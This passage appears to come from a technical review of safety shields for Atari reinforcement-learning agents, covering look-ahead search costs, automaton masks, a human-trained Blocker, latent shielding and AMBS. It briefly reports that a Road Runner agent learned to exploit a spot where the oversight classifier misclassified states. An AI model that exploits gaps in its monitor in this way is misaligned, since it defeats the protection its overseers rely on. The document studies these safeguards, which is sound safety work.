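Giacobbe and Kroening tested the shield on the trained DQN and IQN agents with H = 5, using the same 30 starting states as before. With the shield, both agents satisfied every shallow property in all 30 games without further training. A bound of three steps was enough to fix all the violated properties that the researchers considered simple. If each step lasts four frames, three steps cover 12 frames, close to the 10 frames in the definition of a shallow property.

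Their conference poster gives results for more agents. It lists four shallow properties, which require agents to avoid overheating in Assault, leaving the court in Double Dunk, running out of fuel in Gravitar and surfacing too early in Seaquest. Without a shield, the average share of safe games varied widely between these properties, but Giacobbe and Kroening report that all the agents satisfied all four when shielded.

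The shield helped much less with the harder properties. With or without it, DQN had no safe games for 26 of the 43 properties, and IQN had none for 21. The conference version has 34 properties that are neither shallow nor minimal, and shielding reduced the number of these that no agent satisfied from 23 to 22.

The hard properties that the shield did fix were mostly ones that an agent already satisfied without it from most starting states. These agents usually avoided serious danger by themselves, and the shield only had to correct an occasional late mistake. It could not help an agent that regularly reached states where a violation was unavoidable. The paper's statement that the shield improves the safety "of all agents across all games" is therefore too broad.

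The shielded agents earned only marginally more reward on average, although the researchers had expected that satisfying the properties would help agents score well. The small gain suggests that ordinary training leaves the violations in place partly because an agent that maximises its score gains little from avoiding them. The correlation of 0.69 may therefore mainly reflect that stronger agents are better at both scoring and staying safe.

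### The cost of looking further ahead

The search takes very little extra computation as long as the agent's own choices are safe. The shield can keep the path it has already simulated and extend it by one step at each decision, instead of simulating all H steps again. Giacobbe and Kroening note that unsafe states are fairly rare and that the shield can quickly find a safe path from most states.

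In the worst case, the shield has to try every path before it finds a safe one or learns that there is none. With n actions available at each step, there are up to nᴴ paths. For a game that needs only 6 actions and one that uses all 18, the number of paths grows as follows:

| Look-ahead bound (H) | Paths with 6 actions | Paths with 18 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 18 |
| 3 | 216 | 5,832 |
| 5 | 7,776 | 1,889,568 |
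| 10 | About 60 million | About 3.6 × 10¹² |
| 50 | About 8 × 10³⁸ | About 6 × 10⁶² |

Many of these paths begin with the same actions, so the shield does not have to simulate each one from the start. With 18 possible actions and H = 5, trying every path still takes about 2 million emulator steps per decision. When the agent's own path is safe, a decision takes one new step.

Giacobbe and colleagues also measured how much computation the shield needs at different bounds and report that it grows exponentially with the bound. At small bounds, the shield stays fast even when the agent runs into violations, because it remembers unsafe paths. Their released scripts test every property with bounds up to five.

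Some properties, such as never missing all the pins in Bowling, require a much longer lookahead. To prevent a miss, the shield would have to simulate the ball's path, which takes hundreds of frames, before the agent throws it. Even 200 frames are 50 environment steps, and no computer could search all the action sequences of that length. The trained agents in the conference version did not need a shield for this because they already avoided missing all the pins. But the shield could not reliably prevent misses by an agent that had not yet learned to bowl.

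Giacobbe and Kroening nevertheless call the shield's computational overhead minimal. They are comparing it with what it would take to retrain an agent until it is equally safe, and they applied the shield only to trained agents. A trained agent usually proposes a safe path, which keeps the search short. An agent at the start of training chooses almost at random, so the shield would have to search for alternatives more often, over millions of steps.

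## What look-ahead would cost inside a training run

Goodall and Belardinelli called existing methods "too unwieldy to be used during training", meaning both classical shields and the bounded-prescience shield. Classical shields cannot be used because they need a model that is not available. The bounded-prescience shield does run on Atari games, so the objection to it is computing time. They did not measure that time, but argued that the search takes a lot of computation in the worst case, even for H = 5. Published emulator speeds allow a rough estimate of the time needed.

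### How many steps a search takes

Take a training run of 10 million decisions, the length that Goodall and Belardinelli used. Suppose that the agent has n actions at every step and that the game has no randomness. Suppose also that the shield saves the state after each simulated step, so paths with the same beginning share their first steps. A search that tries everything then takes

n + n² + … + nᴴ

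emulator steps. With 18 actions and H = 5, this is 18 + 324 + 5,832 + 104,976 + 1,889,568 = 2,000,718 steps for one decision. If every decision needed a full search, the emulator would have to run about 2 × 10¹³ steps during training.

Bellemare and colleagues noted that few Atari games distinguish between all 18 actions at every step. With three useful actions and H = 5, a full search covers 3⁵ = 243 paths and takes 363 steps. With six actions, it takes 9,330 steps.

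These figures hold only if engineers know in advance which actions matter. Otherwise, the shield can try all 18 actions in each state, compare the resulting emulator states, and continue only from the distinct ones. Bellemare and colleagues did this in one of their planning programs. For a game with three distinct outcomes per step, each search then takes 121 × 18 = 2,178 emulator steps instead of 363.

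In the cheapest case, when the agent's own choices are safe, the shield needs only about one extra emulator step per decision.

### From steps to hours

*EnvPool* (Weng, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that runs many Atari games in parallel on ordinary processors, and measures its speed on Pong with random actions. The paper counts frames, so the figures below divide its results by four to give environment steps. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through GPU Atari Emulation* (Dalton, Frosio and Garland, 2019) presents CuLE, an emulator that runs thousands of games at once on a graphics processor. The fastest option is *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), a set of Atari games rewritten for graphics processors. The JAXtari paper also tests ALE-VectorEnv, a newer parallel version of the standard software.

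| Software | Hardware | Environment steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loop, one thread | Three different machines | 1,160 to 1,980 |
| EnvPool | Laptop, 12 cores | 12,400 |
| EnvPool | Workstation, 32 cores | 50,100 |
| EnvPool | Server, 256 cores | 267,500 |
| CuLE | One graphics processor | 10,250 to 38,750, depending on the game |
| ALE-VectorEnv | Two 64-core processors | Up to 360,000 |
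| JAXtari | One graphics processor | At least 1 million |

Goodall and Belardinelli trained on a machine with 24 processor cores and one graphics processor, so the workstation is the closest match to their hardware. At 50,000 steps per second, it can run 10 million steps without a shield in 200 seconds. The next table shows how long the emulator would take if every decision needed a full search.

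| Actions | H | Steps per decision | Whole run at 50,000 steps per second | Whole run at 1 million steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 39 | 2 hours | 7 minutes |
| 3 | 5 | 363 | 20 hours | 1 hour |
| 3 | 10 | 88,572 | 205 days | 10 days |
| 6 | 3 | 258 | 14 hours | 43 minutes |
| 6 | 5 | 9,330 | 22 days | 26 hours |
| 6 | 10 | About 73 million | 460 years | 23 years |
| 18 | 3 | 6,174 | 14 days | 17 hours |
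| 18 | 5 | About 2 million | 13 years | 232 days |
| 18 | 10 | About 3.8 × 10¹² | 24 million years | 1.2 million years |

In a game with 18 actions, hardware that runs the simulator 20 times faster allows only about one more step of look-ahead.

The times also hold only if the search keeps the whole machine busy. The bounded-prescience shield follows one path at a time, which uses a single core. At about 2,000 steps per second, a full search with 18 actions and H = 5 takes 17 minutes, compared with 40 seconds if it is spread over the whole workstation. The search also has to run the agent's neural network to rank the actions in each new state, and because it follows a single path, it can't group these runs together. Grouping them on a graphics processor adds little time when thousands of games run at once. Dalton and colleagues found that CuLE's range fell from 41,000–155,000 frames per second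 to 39,000–125,000 when a network chose the actions.

Saving and restoring states adds more work. In the full search with 18 actions and H = 5, the shield restores a saved state before about 94% of the steps. The speed tests don't include this work because they ran games forwards without restoring states. It probably adds little time, because the state of an Atari game is tiny and emulating four frames takes about half a millisecond on one core. In JAXtari, each state is a separate object that never changes, so a program can return to an earlier state by reusing the old object.

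A graphics processor may suit look-ahead search because it runs fastest when all its copies of a game execute the same instructions. Dalton and colleagues started 512 copies from the same state and found that the speed fell by up to 30% as random actions made the games diverge. A look-ahead search also starts every branch from the same state, but it follows each branch for only a few steps, so the branches may have less time to diverge.

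### How often the shield would need a full search

The table gives an upper limit that no real run would reach. If a full search finds no safe path, a violation will follow within H steps whatever the agent does. The search has already covered every possible path to that violation, so the shield does not need to search again until the violation is over. In a game without randomness, the shield therefore needs about one full search for each unavoidable violation.

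The number of violations gives a rough estimate of the total search time. Without a shield, Rainbow committed 24,019 violations in Assault during 10 million decisions. Running one full search for each violation with H = 5 would take 11 days on the workstation with 18 actions, or 75 minutes with six. In Kung-Fu Master, Rainbow committed 612,762 violations, and the same calculation gives 284 days with 18 actions and 32 hours with six.

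A shield would change these counts, because it would prevent some violations and would also have to search after near misses. Some near misses need little search. If the next shot would overheat the gun in Assault, the shield rejects it after one simulated step and may find a safe alternative almost at once. But if the agent's preferred action leads to a violation exactly five steps later, whatever it does in between, the shield may have to simulate every sequence that could follow that action before it tries another one. With 18 actions, that can take up to 111,151 simulated steps.

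### Why training costs more than deployment

The shield has to search more early in training, because an untrained agent proposes unsafe actions more often than a trained one. This may continue until the end of training, because an agent that receives no penalty for rejected actions has no reason to stop proposing them.

The agent's policy also changes during training, so the agent may no longer prefer the path that the shield checked at the last decision. A path that was unsafe before an update is still unsafe afterwards, because the rules of the game have not changed. But if the agent now prefers a different action, the shield has to simulate up to H new steps instead of one. Random exploration has the same effect. With H = 5 and a random action at one decision in ten, a safe agent needs at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 extra steps per decision on average.

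Sticky actions are a much bigger problem. Goodall and Belardinelli trained with them, while Giacobbe and Kroening tested their shield without them. Sticky actions can delay a switch to a new action, so it may take effect in any of the step's four frames or not at all. With 18 actions, the agent can switch to 17 others, each of which can start in any of the four frames, or the old action can continue. This gives 17 × 4 + 1 = 69 possible next states instead of 18. A full search with H = 5 then takes about 1.6 billion steps, nearly 800 times as many as before, and the workstation would need about nine hours for a single decision.

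Even confirming that an agent's own plan is safe takes a lot of computation, because the shield has to check every pattern of delays. If the plan changes action at each step, there are five outcomes per step, and checking five steps takes 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 emulator steps. The shield could check a random sample of these patterns instead, but then it could only estimate the probability of a violation. It could also copy the emulator's random number generator along with the game and predict the delays exactly. That would take little computation, but no robot can predict delays this way, so the experiment would be a poor test of safety methods for the real world.

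Training programs often run many games in parallel. If the program waits for every game to finish its step, each step takes as long as the slowest game. Weng and colleagues found that on their 256-core server, waiting for all the games cut the speed from 891,286 to 427,851 frames per second, even without look-ahead. Searches would make step times vary far more between games. Suppose each game has a 1 in 416 chance of needing a long search at any decision, which is how often Rainbow violated the rules for Assault. With eight games in parallel, about 2% of steps would have to wait for a search. With 2,048 games, the number that Delfosse and colleagues used for their fastest training from pixels, more than 99% would.

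EnvPool can avoid much of this waiting by passing on results from the games that finish first while the others continue. But some learning algorithms need results from all the games at once, and the searches still use processor time that other games could have used.

Researchers also have to repeat their runs. Goodall and Belardinelli trained each agent only once per game because they had limited computing power. Three runs on each of five games would multiply the computing time by 15, and extending each run to the usual 50 million steps would multiply it by another five. The 22 days in the table for six actions and H = 5 would become more than four years.

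### Evidence from planning programs

No published experiment has timed the bounded-prescience shield during training, but researchers have long used the emulator to plan ahead for higher scores. Bellemare and colleagues calculated that looking one second ahead, with 18 possible actions in every frame, would take 18⁶⁰, or about 10⁷⁵, simulation steps. When their program chose an action only once every five frames and was limited to 100,000 simulation steps, it could look ahead about a third of a second. That is four decisions, which have 18⁴ = 104,976 possible sequences, close to the step limit.

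Later programs searched selectively. In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play* (2014), Guo, Singh and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on paths that have gone well in earlier simulations. They reported that planning programs scored far higher than the best learning agents of the time but were orders of magnitude too slow for real-time play. They therefore used the planner offline to produce training data for a neural network that could play in real time. At normal game speed, 10 million decisions take just under eight days, so a program 100 times slower would need more than two years.

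*Planning for Novelty* (2021) gives more precise times for another planner, which looks for states that differ from those it has already seen. Compared with learning agents and a human expert, it was the best player in 30.6% of games with half a second per action. With 32 seconds, it beat human experts in 75.5% of games. Making 10 million decisions would take 58 days at half a second each and about ten years at 32 seconds each.

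A shield has an easier task than these planners, which search at every decision for rewards that may be many steps away. A shield can stop searching as soon as it finds one safe path. The planners' running times therefore show that a deep search at every decision is impractical, but not whether the same is true of a shield that looks three steps ahead and rarely has to search widely.

One of their shortcuts could also help a shield. An early version of the novelty planner keeps a state only if at least one of the console's 128 bytes of memory has a value that byte has not yet had in the search. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the planner can keep at most 128 × 256 = 32,768 states, however far ahead it looks. In a game without randomness, a shield that used this shortcut would never classify an unsafe path as safe. But it could discard the only safe path, so it would lose the guarantee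 of bounded safety.

### Could a short look-ahead be affordable?

Giacobbe and Kroening found that three steps of look-ahead were enough to fix the simple violations. For a game with six useful actions and no sticky actions, a full search at every decision would add at most 14 hours of emulator time to a run on the workstation. Whether this is too much depends on how long training takes without look-ahead. Dalton and colleagues report that Rainbow takes ten days to train on 200 million frames. At that rate, a run of 40 million frames takes two days, and 14 hours would make it about 30% longer. In JAXtari, agents trained with PPO take an average of 32 minutes for 100 million steps, so a run of 10 million takes about three minutes. Full searches could add 43 minutes, which would make training take more than ten times as long, but the run would still be short enough for an ordinary experiment.

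The claim that the bounded-prescience shield is "too unwieldy" is therefore too broad. It is convincing for the setting that Goodall and Belardinelli chose, which has sticky actions and rules such as "never get hit" that often require a longer look-ahead. But it is doubtful, even with the emulators available in 2023, for games with few useful actions, no sticky actions and rules that need only a short look-ahead.

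This is easy to test in JAXtari, whose main set of 15 games includes Gravitar and Seaquest, two of the four games with shallow rules. Delfosse and colleagues warn that the games differ slightly from the originals in timing and collisions. These differences would not weaken the shield in training, as long as the agent trained in the same version that the shield searched.

Researchers could train agents several times each with no shield, with H = 3 and with H = 5. They would need to record total training time, the number of violations, and how many steps each search took, since an average would hide the rare long searches that delay parallel games. A second set of runs should add sticky actions, which Delfosse and colleagues switched off in their experiments. JAXtari stores its source of randomness in the game state, so the search would have to use different random numbers from the real game.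 Otherwise, it would predict the game's random events exactly. If training with H = 3 took less than twice as long as training without a shield, and the agent never broke the shallow rules in the runs without sticky actions, the bounded-prescience shield would be practical for at least this small part of Atari.

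## Cheaper checks that do not look ahead

A look-ahead shield is slow when it has to search many possible futures. A check that judges only the proposed action takes very little computation, and researchers have run such checks at every step of Atari training. Some checks used rules that engineers wrote as automata, and others used a neural network trained to copy a human supervisor.

### Rules written as automata

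A classical shield combines an automaton for the safety rule with a model of the environment. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses only the automaton, so it needs no model of the game. One of its rules forbids "dithering", which in Breakout means moving left, right, left, right, or the reverse. The automaton tracks how much of this pattern the agent's latest moves have completed and enters a violating state when the pattern is complete.

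In the strict version of the method, each environment step goes as follows:

1. A translation function turns the current picture and the agent's preferred action into a symbol, such as "left" or "right".
2. The program looks up which state the automaton would enter after reading this symbol.
3. If that state is a violation, the program tries the agent's next-best action, and continues until it finds one that keeps to the rule.
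4. The game carries out this action, and the automaton moves to its new state.

Checking every action in a game with 18 actions takes at most 18 look-ups in a small table, while a full search five steps ahead can take two million emulator steps. Some rules also need simple image processing to find objects on the screen. As with a classical shield, the agent also observes the automaton's state.

In a milder version, the agent can take any action but loses reward for violations. It receives r − λc, where c is the cost and λ sets the size of the penalty. The cost normally arrives only when a violation happens, so the researchers also tried one that rises as a violation gets closer. They gave each automaton state q a potential

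Φ(q) = (1/2)^(E[t(q)] / t₀)

where t(q) is the number of steps from q to the next violation and t₀ is a fixed reference time. When the automaton moves from q to q′, the cost changes by β(γΦ(q′) − Φ(q)), where β is a weight and γ is the discount factor. Suppose t₀ is 100 steps. A state that is 300 steps from a violation on average has a potential of 0.125, and one that is 10 steps away has a potential of 0.93. The agent therefore pays for moving from the first to the second, and gets a refund if it moves back.

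### Results in Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders

Quint and colleagues trained DQN agents on Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In all three games, they tested a rule against dithering and a rule against moving in the same direction four times in a row. In Seaquest, where the submarine can also move up and down, dithering means any sequence of up to four moves that ends where it began. In Breakout, an additional rule forbade the agent from going three steps in a row without moving towards the ball when the paddle was more than 10 pixels to one side of it. In Space Invaders, the ship had to dodge whenever the nearest bullet was within 12 pixels.

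The table gives violations per 100 steps and the average score per game, both measured after training. "Mask" is the strict version, which had no violations under any rule.

| Game and rule | Violations, plain DQN | Violations, penalty | Score, plain DQN | Score, penalty | Score, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, four moves in one direction | 13.59 | 0.45 | 272 | 297 | 302 |
| Breakout, dithering | 0.12 | 0.0008 | 272 | 264 | 295 |
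| Breakout, paddle near ball | 13.40 | 6.15 | 272 | 315 | 218 |
| Seaquest, four moves in one direction | 9.74 | 2.71 | 2,250 | 1,859 | 1,927 |
| Seaquest, dithering | 1.61 | 0.08 | 2,250 | 1,609 | 2,285 |
| Space Invaders, four moves in one direction | 10.88 | 5.39 | 605 | 599 | 587 |
| Space Invaders, dodging bullets | 0.00 | 0.00 | 605 | 629 | 614 |
| Space Invaders, dithering | 0.53 | 0.00 | 605 | 595 | 627 |

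Penalties at least halved violations wherever any occurred without them. Using a penalty that rises before a violation did not clearly help, since it was part of the best setting for only three of the eight rules. The mask left scores close to those of plain DQN, except with the paddle rule in Breakout, where the researchers say their 10-pixel limit was too strict.

The score results are weaker evidence than the violation results. The researchers picked the penalty settings with the fewest violations but the mask settings with the highest score, which favours the mask when scores are compared. Scores also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 648 for plain DQN in Seaquest. With the dodging rule, agents that trained with the mask and then played without it scored 734, compared with 614 for agents that kept it, although neither group broke the rule. There can have been little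 for the mask to block in those games, so the gap probably comes from chance or from the choice of settings.

When the mask was removed after training, violations stayed rare for most rules, but in Space Invaders the agents trained with it moved in one direction four times in a row more often than agents that had never had a mask (14.62 times per 100 steps).

The researchers used at least 15 combinations of training and evaluation seeds for every setting and trained each agent for 10 million steps, as many as in Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments. Running a check during training is therefore not a problem in itself.

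### What a one-step rule misses

These rules need no look-ahead because the agent can always obey them. After three moves to the left, for example, it can stay still or go right. In the safety game, this means every safe state has a safe action, so the elimination algorithm would delete nothing in its first round. Checking only the next step therefore gives the same guarantee as a classical shield. Quint and colleagues note that all their rules have this property, and that a rule that could leave the agent with no allowed action might need look-ahead.

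Most of the safety properties for Atari are about outcomes, such as losing a life. The current screen and the proposed action aren't enough to determine whether the ship is about to be hit, so engineers have to write a rule about actions, which may not match the original property. The dodging rule covers only the nearest bullet, so the ship could obey it by moving into the path of another one.

*Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) generalizes such rules. For each action, the designer writes a logical formula about the past that states when the agent may take that action. Checking a formula takes time proportional to its length, however long the game has lasted, and the method needs no model of the environment. The researchers prove that these masks can impose any restriction that a classical shield can, given the same information.

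But the designer has to find the right formulas. For the hot-water tank, Varricchione and colleagues use limits of 93 and 4 litres, which come from solving the safety game. Someone therefore still has to work out the consequences of each action by hand, though only once.

Read literally, the published formulas can produce a mask that allows no action. Suppose the agent opens the valve at 93 litres and the level is 94 litres a second later. The agent is not allowed to close the valve, because it has been open for only one second. It is not allowed to leave the valve open either, because the formula for "open" requires a level of 93 or below even when the valve is already open. Applying the limits only when the valve changes would fix this. But the method assumes without checking that an allowed action always exists, whereas the algorithm for a classical shield would have found the problem.

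### A blocker trained on human interventions

Some dangers are easier to recognise than to describe in a rule. In the experiments that Saunders and colleagues compared with penalties, a person decided which actions to block, and a neural network then learned to make the same decisions. Training had three phases:

1. An untrained agent played a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours while one of the researchers watched. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The program recorded every picture and proposed action, and whether the researcher had blocked it.
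2. The researchers paused the game and trained a classifier, the Blocker, to predict these decisions.
3. The Blocker replaced the person, and the agent trained at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker stayed in place permanently, in case the agent forgot what it had learned.

The Blocker gives each proposed action a score and blocks those above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold low, because a missed catastrophe is worse than a harmless action blocked by mistake. In Pong, the Blocker replaced every blocked action with "up". In Space Invaders, it let the ship move as the agent had chosen but stopped it from firing. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again.

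Each check takes one pass through a small network. The Blocker for Pong had two convolutional layers with four filters each and two further layers of ten units, so it was far smaller than the supervised agent's network.

The catastrophes were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Saunders and colleagues chose events that an agent can avoid at the last moment, like the shallow properties of Giacobbe and Kroening. Losing a point in Pong would have been a harder test, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames earlier. To block that mistake, the supervisor would have to be good at the game, and the Blocker would have to learn the same skill from examples.

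Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. Once the supervisor had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed beyond that barrier, where it received no penalties, and so produced no examples for the other two barriers. The researchers estimated that waiting for these examples would take 70 hours, so they started some games with the ship in the centre or on the right.

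### The failure in Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player is a bird that runs from a coyote. Learning agents often discover that they can score more by dying at the right moment, because they then repeat part of the first level. They earn more points there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master.

An early version of the Blocker prevented most of these deaths at first. After 16 million frames, however, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. This position looked different from the Blocker's training examples, and the Blocker failed to prevent the deaths there. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

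Random exploration had led the agent to a situation that the Blocker misclassified, and the agent then learned to return because it earned extra points there. A classifier can therefore be accurate on recorded examples and still fail during training, because the agent's behaviour changes and tends to settle where the classifier's errors let it earn more reward.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among their 20,000 training frames and trained the Blocker again. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. This is 50 times lower than the rate of 0.005 without oversight, but the agent still died once in every 10,000 frames.

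### The cost of human oversight

The Blocker is cheap to run, but its training examples take human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate this as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs for each observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker has to learn from, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about four and a half hours.

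The value of ρ was low because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes so often. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid them, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been this careful from the beginning, collecting 120 examples would have taken

0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds

or about 110 days without a break. With this method, a safer agent takes longer to supervise.

Dangers that appear late in a game have the same effect. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a large building with many ledges. The researchers estimated that an agent of the time might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and that a person would need at least a year to watch it play. They concluded that their version of the method would not extend to other Atari games.

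One suggested remedy is to call the supervisor only when the agent approaches something unfamiliar. But building a program that decides when to call and never overlooks a new danger is nearly as hard as the original problem. Saunders adds in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020) that a complete handover may be impossible in many settings, because agents can meet new situations late in training. Researchers in robotics are still trying to reduce the human's share of the work. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a system in which a second learning agent decides when to intervene, which correction to make and when to return control, while a person remains ready to take over.

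### Rule checkers for language-model agents

Rule checks are also fast for agents built on language models, which carry out tasks by running code or controlling other tools. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response, such as asking the user to confirm a payment to anyone outside the family. For agents that run code, checking the conditions took an average of 2.83 milliseconds, while the tasks averaged 25.4 seconds. Asking another language model to judge risky operations is much slower. In *AgentBouncer* (2026), this raised the average time for a software task from 60 to 108 seconds, while AgentSpec's rules added very little. The rules have the same weakness as those for Atari. When Wang and colleagues had a language model write them, a rule to protect important configuration files could miss any file that the examples had not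 named. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), checkers of this type guarantee safety for only one step or a few steps ahead.

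## Shields that look ahead in a learned world model

A rule checker checks only the next step, and an exhaustive search of the emulator becomes too slow after a few more steps. A shield can look further ahead with less computation by simulating a few hundred possible futures and counting how many contain a violation. Researchers have done this in a world model, a neural network that learns from the agent's experience to predict what the environment will do next. A shield that uses a world model doesn't need the game's rules or the emulator's saved states. But it is approximate, because the world model can be wrong and the simulated futures may not include a dangerous one that could occur.

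### Latent shielding

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced this approach under the name latent shielding. The paper builds the shield into Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy inside that model. Dreamer compresses what it has observed into a latent state, a short list of numbers, and the world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the agent's action. The shield adds a network that classifies latent states as safe or unsafe. This network learns from labels the agent receives after each real step, which show whether the agent has broken the safety rule.

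When the agent proposes an action, the shield works as follows:

1. It simulates a fixed number of futures, each H steps long. They all begin with the proposed action and continue with actions from the agent's own policy, plus a little random noise.
2. It counts the futures in which the classifier detects a violation.
3. If their share exceeds a threshold, it tries the other actions until it finds a safe one. If it finds none, the agent acts at random.

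The bounded-prescience shield may have to try every sequence of actions, whereas a latent shield simulates the sequences that the agent is likely to choose.

A learned shield can also hinder its own training. An untrained classifier might label every state unsafe. The shield would then stop the agent from exploring, so the classifier would never get the data it needs to improve. He et al. therefore phased the shield in. In one task they left it off for the first 10 episodes, used it in every third episode and then in every second, and kept it on after 30 episodes. Agents trained this way consistently earned more reward over the first 100 episodes than agents with the shield on from the start.

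They tested the method in two small environments. In one, the agent saw a picture of a grid world with forbidden squares. In the other, it controlled a car that had to stop close to the edge of a cliff, and the controls sometimes repeated the previous action. The shield looked two steps ahead in the grid world and six in the car environment. Goodall and Belardinelli later gave its look-ahead as 15 steps, but that was the length of the simulations in which Dreamer trained its policy. The table shows the average number of violations during training over five runs.

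| Environment | No shield | Latent shield | Bounded-prescience shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, same layout every time | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| Grid, new layouts | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| Car, controls stick 10% of the time | 90 | 58 | 24 |
| Car, controls stick 50% of the time | 158 | 92 | 80 |

The bounded-prescience shield, which searched the real simulator, prevented more violations in every case. It can therefore work during training when there are few actions and the search is short. With the car, it simulated 1,024 futures at each step, which is the number of possible five-action sequences when there are four actions, while the latent shield needed at most 20.

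On new grid layouts, the latent shield reduced training violations by only 8%, well within the variation between runs. It helped much more after training, cutting violations from about 34 per episode to 4.5. He et al. accept that an agent of this kind has to visit unsafe states during training to learn what they are.

### The parts of approximate model-based shielding

Goodall and Belardinelli applied the idea to Atari in 2023 with a method called approximate model-based shielding (AMBS). Its world model comes from DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer. Each latent state consists of a memory and 32 variables with 32 possible values each. The network calculates the memory from the previous latent state and action. The memory lets the model track things that a single frame does not show. During play, the network sets the variables using the memory and the current picture. In a simulation there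 is no picture, so it predicts them from the memory alone.

Goodall and Belardinelli added a cost predictor to this model. They trained it to output 0 for a safe state and 10 for a violation, using the safety labels that Giacobbe and colleagues wrote for the bounded-prescience shield. The predictor can output any number, so when a violation is likely but its exact timing is uncertain, it can spread the cost over several consecutive steps.

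A classical shield can look up a safe action in its table, but AMBS has no table, so it trains a backup policy inside the world model to minimize future costs without regard to the score. If engineers already know a safe response, such as braking in a car, they can use that instead.

The errors of a world model build up as a simulation gets longer, so AMBS stops after 15 steps. Two further networks, the safety critics, estimate what happens next. Each critic looks at a latent state s and estimates

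V(s) = E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …]

which is the total cost to expect if the task policy stays in control. The c's are the predicted costs and γ is 0.997. The shield uses the lower of the two estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate costs and would make the shield too cautious. Another predictor ends the sum at the first violation, so the true value of V(s) can never exceed 10.

### How the shield checks an action

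At each environment step, the task policy proposes an action and the shield does the following:

1. It simulates 512 futures of 15 steps each. They begin with the proposed action and continue with the task policy.
2. It calculates the cost of each future as c₁ + γc₂ + … + γ¹³c₁₄ plus the lower of the two critics' estimates for the fifteenth state.
3. It counts a future as safe if this cost is below 10γ²⁹, or about 9.17.
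4. If at least 99% of the futures are safe, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

The threshold in step 3 is the discounted cost of a violation exactly 30 steps away. A violation after 10 steps would have a discounted cost of 9.73, above the threshold, and one after 40 steps would have a discounted cost of 8.89, below it. The critics are meant to extend a 15-step simulation to a horizon of 30 steps, or two seconds of play. The published formula does not discount the critics' estimate for the 14 steps before it, so the shield may also react to some violations slightly more than 30 steps away.

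This extension has a weakness even if the critics are perfectly accurate, because they estimate an average cost. Suppose every simulated future ends in a state with a 50% chance of a violation during the next 15 steps and no danger after that. The critics would correctly estimate the expected cost at just under 5. This is far below 9.17, so all 512 futures would count as safe and the shield would allow an action with a 50% risk. The critics help when a violation is nearly certain, such as when a submarine no longer has enough oxygen to reach the surface. They are much less reliable when the outcome depends on chance.

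The 99% in step 4 comes from two settings. Goodall and Belardinelli allow a 10% risk of a violation within the horizon and assume that the estimate may be wrong by up to 9 percentage points. The required fraction of safe futures is therefore 1 − 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.99. At least 507 of the 512 futures must be safe, so the backup policy takes over if six or more are unsafe. The shield does not check the backup policy's action.

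### What the theorems require

The number of simulations comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples. Let μ be the true probability that the next 30 steps are safe, and let μ̃ be the share of m simulated futures that are safe. If the simulations use a perfect model, then

P(|μ̃ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

where ε is the error allowed. To keep the probability of a larger error at or below δ, the shield needs

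m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

simulations. With ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.1, this is 185. The number of actions does not appear in the formula, and neither does the number of steps.

With a learned model, part of the error comes from the model itself. Goodall and Belardinelli set aside half of ε for it, which leaves the other half for sampling. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many simulations, so the requirement becomes

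m ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / ε²

or 740 with the same settings.

They used 512 simulations. Only overestimates of safety are dangerous, and counting only those errors lowers the required number from 740 to 569. With 512 simulations, the probability of a dangerous error is at most about 0.13, close to the roughly 0.1 that Goodall and Belardinelli gave in an earlier study with the same settings. The AMBS paper instead lists a failure probability of 0.01, which would require 1,138 simulations with a learned model; 512 would be enough only if the model were perfect.

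The requirement on the model is much harder to meet. For every state, the total variation distance between the model's next-state distribution and the true one must be at most ε/30 = 0.003. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of next states. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that the bound may only need to hold for states that matter for safety, but they did not measure the model's error for any Atari game.

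Even 0.003 is slightly too high. The proof compares how often the game and the model visit each state on average, but safety depends on the whole path. Suppose the game is safe in some situation, but the model predicts a violation with probability 0.003 at each step. Over 30 steps, the predicted risk is 1 − 0.997³⁰ ≈ 0.086, which is almost all of the 0.09 error allowance. The proof set aside only half of that allowance for the model. A limit of 0.0015 per step would fix the problem.

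Another theorem gives the amount of experience that would ensure a given accuracy in an environment small enough for a program to count every transition. In each state, the agent must have tried every action it is reasonably likely to take at least

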